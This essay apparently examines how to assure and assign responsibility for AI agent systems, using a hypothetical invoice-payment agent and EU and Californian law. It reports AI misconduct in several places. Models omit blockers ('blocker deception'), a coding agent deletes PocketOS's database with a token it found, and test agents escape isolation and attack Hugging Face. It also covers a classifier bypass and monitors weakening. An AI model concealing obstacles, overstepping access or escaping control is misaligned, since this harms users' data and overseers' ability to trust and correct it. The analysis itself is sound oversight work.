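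A monitor may miss more when the company switches to a newer model, even if nobody has changed the monitor. According to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), monitors that read a model's reasoning are becoming less dependable because newer models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. The company can measure any decline only by having the new model, or people imitating it, attempt forbidden actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

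The review of the payment guard's code remains valid after a change of model, but the new model may propose more wrong payments for the guard to stop. In the company's error budget, the agent proposed at most 100 wrong payments per 100,000 invoices, and the guard and the clerks together let through five of them. If a new model proposed 200, they would let through ten at the same rate. That would use up the allowance of one wrong payment in 10,000 and leave nothing for errors in the supplier records.

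### Instructions that exist only in Codex

Developers may repair a weakness in a new model by changing their own scaffolds. In two tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, failed more often than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under "blocker deception". *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also from OpenAI, reports that instructions added in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

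But OpenAI also sells the models through its API, and a company that builds its own agent on the API writes its own prompts. Unless the company adds similar instructions, it gets the model without the remedy for its weakness. OpenAI's result is evidence about the models in Codex. It is encouraging for other integrators because it shows that instructions can reduce the weakness, but they still have to find out whether their own wording works in their own scaffold.

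This weakness could lead the invoice company to pay for goods it never received. At step 5, the agent must check the delivery records to confirm that the goods arrived, but if that week's file is missing, the model may carry on without mentioning it. The company could instruct the model to report missing files. But because the scaffold runs the search, a few lines of code could hold the payment when a file is missing, whatever the model writes. The code would also work with the next model, whereas the company would have to test an instruction again.

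### One model with and without its classifiers

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen for requests about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the cybersecurity classifiers, and Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations that defend important software. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version that kept the cybersecurity classifiers but not the biology and chemistry ones.

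The classifiers are part of the scaffold because they sit outside the model's weights, but they run on the provider's side and customers can't switch them off. Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks when Anthropic tested it with the classifiers set to block requests, even though Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which has the same weights, as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model in the world. The tests did not include attempts to evade the classifiers, so they measured how well the classifiers work against people who don't try to evade them.

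Some evidence about one of these products also applies to the other. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model is the same. That is reasonable for the more than 95% of sessions in which no classifier intervened. In the rest, Opus 4.8 wrote some of the answers, so those sessions require evidence about that model too. If the invoice company used Fable 5, a classifier might send a laboratory supplier's invoice for chemicals to Opus 4.8, and testing the agent on invoices for office furniture would not show how well it handles the chemical invoice.

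Three days after the release, on 12 June, the US government placed export controls on both products. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the following account. The government issued the order after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both products for everyone. The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

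Anthropic's account does not quote the government's reasons, so we have to infer the government's position from its actions. The government evidently considered the reported bypass serious enough to restrict access at once, and it lifted the restrictions after working with Anthropic on a new classifier. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

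Anthropic says the bypass gave nobody any dangerous new ability. It found that several less capable models could produce the results in the report. It had also set the classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argues that the bypass only let through requests within this margin. It nevertheless trained the new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

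The comparison with weaker models supports Anthropic's view of this bypass. It does not settle whether the government was wrong to act, because one successful bypass is a reason to suspect others. Anthropic itself thinks nobody can make a model fully resistant to such methods. When an assurance case depends on a classifier to keep the public from using a model's most dangerous abilities, a flaw in the classifier puts the whole case in doubt until someone establishes how large the flaw is.

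The episode also shows two practical advantages of protection outside the weights. Anthropic could withdraw the product from every user on the same day, and it replaced the faulty part in less than three weeks without training a new main model. For customers, however, same-day withdrawal was a risk. A company that pays 2,000 invoices a month would have had about 1,200 to process during the suspension, and evidence about an agent built on Fable 5 would not have helped it process them.

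### Models that anyone can download

None of these controls work once people can download a model's weights. Users can run the model on their own computers, in any scaffold or none, and the developer can't withdraw their copies. Someone who wants to misuse the model will usually put it in a scaffold that has the tools but lacks the safeguards. The only remaining protection is then in the weights, and evidence about the developer's own product doesn't show what that person can do.

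The Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Without the removal, the score would have risen 57.5 points from the previous model's 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the increase. Much of what a hacker needs is probably ordinary skill with software, which a developer can't remove without making the model less useful.

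The comparison with Fable 5 is rough, because the tests were different and a score on a hacking test does not measure harm, but it suggests how the two kinds of protection differ. Fable 5's classifiers stopped all progress in tests where no one tried to evade them, but they protect only while Anthropic runs them. Removing training material had a much smaller effect, but that effect remains when the weights are copied or run elsewhere, though a skilled user could undo it by training the model on the missing material.

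Protection built into the weights also applies equally to every user. Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to the people who defend power companies while keeping its hacking abilities from the public, but Moonshot's change weakened the model for defenders and attackers alike. If the removal turns out to be too mild, Moonshot can correct this in its next model but not in the copies people already have.

Whether to put protection in the scaffold or in the model's weights therefore depends on whether the person running the system wants it. The invoice company wants its payment guard and has no reason to remove it, and the guard is much easier to examine than a model's weights. For accidents in a product like this, protection in the scaffold is better in almost every way. An attacker with a downloaded model will discard any scaffold that gets in the way, so a claim about misuse has to rest on what the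 weights can do. If they can do something dangerous, a claim that the developer's scaffold will prevent it holds only while the developer controls the weights.

Downloadable weights help with assurance because a model on the company's own server does not change without notice, and no order to its developer can switch it off. Ben Sghaier and colleagues hosted their model themselves to avoid unannounced changes. The company's evidence about such a model would stay valid until the company itself changed something in the system.

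### What to retest

For each piece of evidence, the company can write down which parts of the system took part in producing it. When one of those parts changes, the company repeats the test. When none of them does, it keeps the result. (Whether the change also counts as a "substantial modification" in law is a separate matter.) For the invoice agent, this gives:

| Evidence | New model | Scaffold change outside the guard | Change to the guard |
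| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rate of wrong payments that the agent proposes | Repeat | Repeat | Keep, unless its messages to the model change |
| Catch and false-alarm rates of the checks | Repeat | Repeat | Keep, unless its messages to the model change |
| Tests with hidden instructions in invoices | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Alarm thresholds of monitors | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat if the model's behaviour changes |
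| Review of the guard's code | Keep | Keep | Repeat |
| Attempts to pay without going through the guard | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Share of wrong payments that clerks miss | Repeat | Repeat if they see different cases | Repeat if they see different cases |
| Audit of supplier records | Keep | Keep | Keep |

Every column includes the attempts to bypass the guard because they take little effort and a mistake there would undermine everything else. After a change of model, they should include runs in which the new model itself looks for another way to pay. The clerks' figure depends on the model because clerks who are good at spotting the old model's mistakes may be poor at spotting the new one's.

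Not every "scaffold change" needs the same tests. Changing a colour on the clerks' screen doesn't require replaying invoices. Changes to prompts, tool descriptions, retries, the text that tools return or the way the scaffold shortens a long history all affect what the model receives, so they need the full set of tests in that column. If the company can't tell whether an update affects what the model receives, it should assume that it does.

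The tests themselves can run from cheap to expensive:

1. Run 50 varied invoices. If the change breaks one invoice in ten, as an unreadable tool format easily could, this has a 99.5% chance of revealing it. If the change breaks one in 1,000, the chance is only 5%.
2. Replay 3,000 invoices and count the wrong payments that the agent proposes. A clean result supports a rate of at most one in 1,000, which is what the company's budget requires of the agent.
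3. Compare cost and the number of held payments with those of the old configuration. A sharp rise in either is a warning even if accuracy is unchanged.
4. Give the new configuration a tenth of the real invoices for a month, with a clerk approving each payment, before it takes over the rest.

Removing part of the scaffold counts as changing it. If a better model seems to make a verifier unnecessary, the company can replay the same 3,000 invoices with and without the verifier. Removing the guard requires more evidence, because the company would have to show that the agent alone meets the limit of one wrong payment in 10,000. That takes at least 30,000 invoices without a wrong payment, and the company would have to repeat the test with every new model.

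Nobody could run all of this for ten releases a week, so the company should pin the version of every part it can, turn off automatic updates and accept a new release perhaps once a quarter, or sooner for a security fix. It should also change one part at a time, because overlapping changes, like those to Claude Code in spring 2026, make it hard to find the cause of a decline.

Keeping versions fixed does not prevent changes on the provider's side, such as a new classifier that sends more requests to a weaker model. To detect those changes, the company could run the same 300 invoices through the agent every week. If a change made the agent fail on one invoice in 100, each run would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. The company should record which model answered each call, if the provider reports it, and count fallback answers separately.

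The company also needs a tested substitute for any model that its developer or a government could withdraw overnight. Before relying on such a model, the company should run a second model through the same tests in the same scaffold, and repeat them whenever the scaffold changes. If it can't afford that, its clerks are the substitute, and it should find out how many invoices they can process by hand each day.

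## Who answers when the system fails

Even a company that retests after every change will eventually send a wrong payment. By then several firms have had a hand in the agent, and each can usually name another whose part failed. People who ask which of them is responsible may be asking any of four things:

- Who *caused* the failure, in the sense that it would not have happened if they had acted differently?
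- Who was *able to prevent* it, with what they knew at the time and at a reasonable cost?
- Who is *answerable* for it, and so owes the others an explanation and a repair?
- Who is *liable*, meaning that a court would make them pay?

The party that caused a failure is often not the one that could have prevented it, is answerable for it or is liable for it. A supplier whose odd invoice layout confuses the software helps cause a wrong payment but could hardly have prevented it. The company's bank might have prevented it by querying an unusual amount, though it did nothing to cause it. A finance director who approved buying the agent is answerable for how it performs, even if she never saw the invoice. An employer can be liable for an employee's mistake even if it did nothing wrong itself.

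### One wrong payment, five parties

Suppose the invoice company bought its agent from an integrator, which built it around another firm's model. The packaging firm sends a bill for 4,200 euros. After an update, a text-extraction tool from yet another firm reads this as 42,000. The model receives that figure along with a purchase order for 4,200, and its output attributes the difference to several orders being billed together. The integrator's code still compares the two amounts, but after customers complained about false alarms, the integrator changed it to show a yellow warning instead of stopping the payment. The invoice company has also doubled the number of invoices it handles without hiring another clerk. The clerk sees a known supplier, a verified account and a yellow warning like dozens of others that day, and she approves the payment.

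| Party | Part in causing it | Chance to prevent it | Likely legal position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | The model explained away a tenfold difference | Small for this invoice; further training might make such errors rarer | Its contract with the integrator probably limits damages |
| Tool supplier | Its update misread the amount | Good, if it tests updates on ordinary invoices | The same |
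| Integrator | It turned a block into a warning | Very good, since the old code would have stopped the payment | Depends on what it promised the company |
| Company (the deployer) | It gave the clerk more than she could check | Good | Bears the loss until it recovers the money from someone |
| Clerk | She approved the payment | Depends on her time and on what the screen showed | In many countries, employees rarely have to repay ordinary mistakes |

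All five caused the payment, because a different choice by any of them would have stopped it. They differ much more in how easily they could have prevented it. The integrator had working code that would have caught this error, but removed that protection from every customer at once.

Each party is also answerable for something different. The tool supplier has to explain how the update passed its tests, and the company has to explain its staffing. The legal question may matter least here, because in most legal systems the packaging firm has to return the extra 37,800 euros. If the money had gone to a fraudster, the company would be looking for someone else to cover the loss.

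### Whether the clerk's approval carries control

After such a payment, the most visible fact is that a named person approved it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned against stopping at that fact. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human closest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and its makers.

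One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Investigators could truthfully report that the operators had made mistakes, but the panel's designers had decided what the operators could know.

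The same test applies to the clerk. Suppose 120 payments a day carry the yellow warning, and the company allows her two hours for approvals, or one minute each. Opening the purchase order and comparing it with the invoice takes three minutes. However careful she is, she can compare only 40 of the 120, so a wrong payment has about a one-in-three chance of a proper check. For the other 80, her click looks like a decision, but she has no means of making one. The integrator determined the number of warnings, and the company determined the hours.

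The company can find out how much control she has by planting wrong payments in her queue under different conditions. If she catches 30% of them on a normal day and 95% when she has fewer warnings and more time, the conditions explain most of her misses. If she catches 30% either way, the fault probably lies in her training, her care or what the screen shows.

The concept doesn't excuse everyone involved in a failure. When a supplier's bank account changes, the clerk has to telephone the supplier before she releases the payment. The call takes a few minutes and gives her information the agent didn't have, and nobody penalises her for delaying the payment. If she ticks the box without calling, she isn't excused, because she has real control and doesn't use it.

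### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a company called Railway hosted the database. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it had found. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and the outage lasted about 30 hours.

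PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed two suppliers, Railway and Cursor. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026), he complained that Railway's API carried out the deletion without a confirmation step and did not separate test data from live data. Railway also stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so they were deleted with it, and the newest copy he could recover was three months old. According to The Tech Outlook, he also questioned Cursor's safety measures, since Cursor advertises guardrails against destructive actions.

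Railway's chief executive first replied that such a deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible". In a more measured post later on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab argued that agents were stretching the assumptions behind the interface, and pointed to the product's existing guardrails. People who deleted a volume through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it. But when a program sent the same command, the deletion was immediate and permanent, until Railway changed this that week. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* described this explanation as an apparent admission of some fault.

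Others trace the failure to the customer. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, began the story with PocketOS letting the agent work with production-level access. But Crane says he did not know what the token could do, and The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"* likewise reported that the company hadn't realised the token allowed that kind of access.

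The public quarrel was mainly between Crane and Railway, but the other two firms could also defend themselves. Cursor could argue that no agent product can know the permissions of every token a customer leaves within its reach. Even so, a guardrail that a firm advertises should cover the destructive commands its customers are likely to meet. Anthropic could argue that it supplied a model and that others decided which commands the model's output could trigger. But a model that guesses before it deletes something has a fault regardless of the system around it.

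The evidence about the agent's reasons is poor. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had violated every principle it was given. News reports called this a confession. The Verge rightly advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot. A model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the action. The command and Railway's response to it are much better evidence.

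TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway restored the data within an hour of its chief executive stepping in. Nobody has settled how to divide the blame, but Railway did not have to wait for that to fix the problem. By giving programs the same 48 hours as people, it protected all its customers from this mistake, whichever agent, model or employee might make it next, while PocketOS could have protected only itself.

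### Tracing a failure to a component

In the PocketOS case, a single command caused the damage. An invoice may pass through dozens of model calls before anything goes wrong, and integrators would like software to find the faulty call.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested how well models can identify the cause of a failure in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). They collected failed runs from 127 systems of cooperating agents, and human annotators marked the agent and the step responsible. The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) did better on the same data by using a model to assess whether correcting each suspect step would have made the run succeed. It found the right step in 47% of the simpler, automatically generated systems and 29% of the hand-built ones. Newer models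 may well improve on this, but this accuracy is far too low to decide who is liable, though it is enough to help an engineer decide where to look first.

The annotators also used a definition better suited to debugging than to assigning blame. They looked for the earliest step at which a correction would have turned failure into success. In the wrong payment of 42,000 euros, that step was the extraction tool's. The integrator's weakened check and the clerk's approval came later, so the method would never select them, even though both were meant to catch such errors.

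Experiments can do better than reading the record. The company could replay the invoice 20 times, changing one part in each set of replays. Here are some invented results:

| Change made for the replay | Wrong payment reaches the supplier |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18 of 20 |
| Previous version of the extraction tool | 0 of 20 |
| A different model | 3 of 20 |
| The comparison blocks the payment again | 0 of 20 |

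The tool's update, the model and the weakened check were all causes, because replacing any one of them prevents most or all of the wrong payments. Two of the replacements each prevent all the wrong payments on their own, and the third prevents five-sixths of them, so the company can't turn these results into shares of blame that add up to 100%. Replays can establish that a part made a difference, but how much its maker should pay depends on what the maker had promised or could reasonably have foreseen.

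Running such replays also requires access to all the parts. Neumann and Singh (2026) argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that usually nobody has it. Each firm in an AI supply chain sees and controls only its own components, and the path between them may change from one request to the next. Auditors mostly examine either the model alone, which leaves out everything the other firms added, or the finished application from outside, which can show that the result is bad but not how it came about. Publishing the model's weights does not solve this, since the code around an open model can remain closed.

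In their example, an employee tells a company's mental-health chatbot "I'm feeling overwhelmed", and a database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. Another firm's classifier classifies these messages together as a mental-health crisis, which triggers a crisis plan, and an open model writes a therapeutic reply. The employee's passing complaint ends up as a formal report. No component obviously malfunctioned, so auditing each one separately might not reveal a problem.

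Neumann and Singh want audits that follow these *cascades*, the chains of effects from one component to the next. They illustrate their argument with examples, but they don't offer a tested method. They borrow the comparison of an AI supply chain to a blended soup, in which nobody can tell which ingredient tastes off. The comparison seems too pessimistic for a system like the invoice agent, where an engineer can swap one part and rerun the same invoice. But it holds for the company as a customer, which can't swap parts inside the integrator's product or see what passes between them.

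### Records that make an allocation checkable

A replay is possible only if someone kept what went into the original run. For the wrong payment, the parties would need these records:

| Record | Who can keep it | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The exact model version that answered each call, including any fallback | Developer and integrator | Had the model changed since the tests? |
| The full text sent to the model and its reply | Integrator | Did the model receive the purchase order? |
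| The version, input and output of every tool | Tool supplier and integrator | Was the amount already wrong before the model read it? |
| The result of each check: passed, failed or did not run | Integrator | Did the comparison find the difference? |
| The rules and permissions in force at the time | Company and integrator | Who turned the block into a warning, and when? |
| What the clerk's screen showed, and how long she had it open | Company | Could she have seen the error? |

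All the records of one invoice should carry the same run number, or nobody will be able to match the tool supplier's files with the integrator's. The records also need protection against later editing, because each firm keeps the evidence about its own conduct. When a run ends, each firm can send the others a *hash* of its records, a short code computed from their contents. If anyone alters a record afterwards, the records will no longer match the hash that the other firms hold. The firms do not have to show each other bank details or trade secrets unless a dispute arises.

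Some evidence will still be missing. If the developer retires the model version that made the mistake, nobody can replay the run with it. The company could ask for a contract that keeps each version available for a fixed period after the last payment, or at least requires notice before a version is retired. The company should also keep its records longer than a few months, since a duplicate payment may surface only in the yearly audit.

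### What European law assigns to whom

Two main European Union laws cover these parties. The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) imposes duties on firms before anything goes wrong, and the revised product liability directive (2024/2853) determines who compensates an injured person.

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and give firms that build on them enough information to understand their abilities and limits. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, secure the models and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. An integrator does not become the provider of a general-purpose model by putting a scaffold around it. Under guidelines the Commission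 issued in July 2025, a firm that trains the model further generally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training.

The duties depend on how a system is used, and the heaviest apply to a list of *high-risk* uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A high-risk system must record events automatically, and its provider must design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must assign that oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, which is close to the test that the clerk's approval failed. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. The timetable matters little to the invoice company, because paying suppliers isn't on the list.

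That could change if the company starts using the agent to score the creditworthiness of sole traders before paying them in advance. Scoring the credit of individuals is a high-risk use, so under Article 25 of the Act the company would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The same happens to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system or makes a *substantial modification* to one that remains high-risk. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it in its assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the intended purpose. An integrator that expects to replace the model every few months can therefore cover those replacements in its first assessment.

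The original provider must still give the new one the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out having its system turned into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier of its tools and components, setting out the information and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. No such agreement is compulsory for an ordinary invoice agent, so the integrator gets only the information and help it can negotiate from the extraction firm.

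The product liability directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. It expressly treats software as a product. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer of the finished product is liable, and so is the maker of any defective component that the manufacturer built in. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market or into service counts as its manufacturer.

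None of this would help the invoice company recover its 37,800 euros. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for business, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally. Contract and national law still govern a wrong payment between two firms. The Commission had also proposed a directive to make it easier to sue over negligent uses of AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

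The rules matter more for an agent that answers patients' questions. Suppose its scaffold drops a note about a drug allergy, the model recommends that drug, and the patient falls ill. The patient can claim against the integrator as manufacturer. The model's developer is probably a component maker, though courts have not yet decided how this applies to a model that a product calls over the internet. The developer also has a defence here, because the defect came from the design of the product around its component. If both firms were liable, the patient could recover the full sum from either and leave them to divide it between themselves.

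A firm's records also affect whether it is held liable. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A firm that never kept logs has none to disclose and may avoid that presumption. But it will struggle to prove that another firm's component was at fault, and the court can still presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

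### California's suit against OpenAI

The United States has no comparable federal law on who is responsible for an AI system, so state officials are trying to apply older laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which agents being tested escaped their isolated environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* is mostly about the safeguards and oversight around the models. It alleges that OpenAI knew its experimental models were dangerous, deliberately left out the safeguards it puts into released products, and tested the models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the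 attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint therefore calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the state's investigation.

At a press conference, Bonta denied that the models' independence changes who answers for them. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said (quoted in Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). By contrast, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". That may fairly describe the immediate cause, but it doesn't identify anyone who can be held responsible or pay.

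OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, also quotes him as saying that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

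The claim that the problem is general has some support. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that models from other developers also entered real systems during tests, and that METR has testified to Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. But common precautions can still be inadequate. If OpenAI's precautions were typical, the danger is more widespread, but this attack was no harder to foresee.

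The court has not decided anything yet, and California still has to prove its account of what OpenAI knew and did. The state relies on two laws, and both raise open questions. Its Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its public nuisance law covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, and the court will have to decide whether a risk to everyone with an internet connection qualifies.

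The possible penalty is also uncertain because it depends on how the court counts violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) puts it at 2,500 dollars per violation for each of the two defendants. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by each defendant, the total would be 400,000 dollars, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be far higher if the court counted every customer whom a misleading statement reached. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests models, which would probably matter more to the company.

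Whatever the court decides, the case will not settle how to divide responsibility among firms, because OpenAI developed the models and ran the tests itself, so it was in effect developer, integrator and deployer at once. An invoice company with five parties to choose from will get limited guidance from the judgment.

### Where to put the main duty

The law leaves much of the responsibility for failures unassigned, so the people who write contracts, standards and new statutes have to decide who should carry the main duty.

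The argument for holding the developer responsible is that thousands of companies share its model and none of them can change the weights. If a certain wording misleads the model, the developer can correct the weakness once for all of them. The suspension in June 2026 also showed that a developer can withdraw a product from everyone on the same day. Developers are few, so regulators can watch them closely, and most are rich enough to pay. California also argues in its complaint that it is unfair for the public to bear the cost of protecting itself from a company's unsafe experiments.

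However, the developer doesn't know what the model will be used for. In the example, it could not have known that an integrator would weaken a check or that a company would overload a clerk. If developers were held responsible for such choices, they would have to charge every customer for the risks created by the most careless ones, or forbid whole fields of use. This objection is weaker against duties that concern only the model, such as investigating hidden goals or publishing error rates, and it doesn't apply when the developer runs the system itself, as OpenAI did in July.

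The integrator is the natural party to answer for failures caused by how the parts interact. It selects the model, writes the prompts and the checks, and can test the configuration that customers will use. It is also the only party that receives both the developer's assumptions about the model and the deployer's requirements. Product liability law has likewise long started with the maker of the finished product, because an injured person can't be expected to work out which part failed.

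Many integrators are small, though, and buy the model on terms they can't negotiate. The model may change without notice, and nobody outside the developer can inspect how it was trained. A firm with ten employees might owe millions for a fault it had no way to find, and if it goes bankrupt, the victims get nothing. The European directive partly addresses this by letting an injured person also claim from the maker of a defective component. For purely commercial losses, the company must get similar protection by contract, for example by requiring the integrator to carry insurance.

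Deployers decide how much harm a failure can do. The invoice company sets the payment limit, the permissions and the number of clerks, and it keeps the profit from using the agent. It also knows, as no developer could, that a 42,000-euro bill from this packaging firm would be extraordinary. If it bore none of the loss, it would have little reason to pay for enough clerks. PocketOS, likewise, could easily have limited what its agent could reach if it had known what the token allowed.

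That last condition is the problem with putting the main duty on deployers, who usually know least about how the product works and rely on what its makers tell them. Crane had bought a product advertised as protecting against destructive actions, and had no reason to expect that Railway's dashboard and its programming interface would treat the same command differently. If customers bear all such losses, the supplier of an unsafe default has little reason to change it, even when an afternoon's work would protect them all.

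A contract can assign each kind of failure to whoever could prevent it most cheaply. For the invoice agent, the tool supplier would answer for misread amounts on typed invoices, the integrator for any check that it weakens or that fails to run, and the company for permissions and staffing. The developer would answer for error rates worse than those it published, as long as the conditions attached to them held. This works only if the parties can find out which kind of failure occurred. Where several happened together, as they did here, the contract also needs a rule for dividing the loss. The integrator is usually the best party to pay the victim until the others' shares are settled in a product like this one, provided it has insurance and can recover the money from them afterwards.
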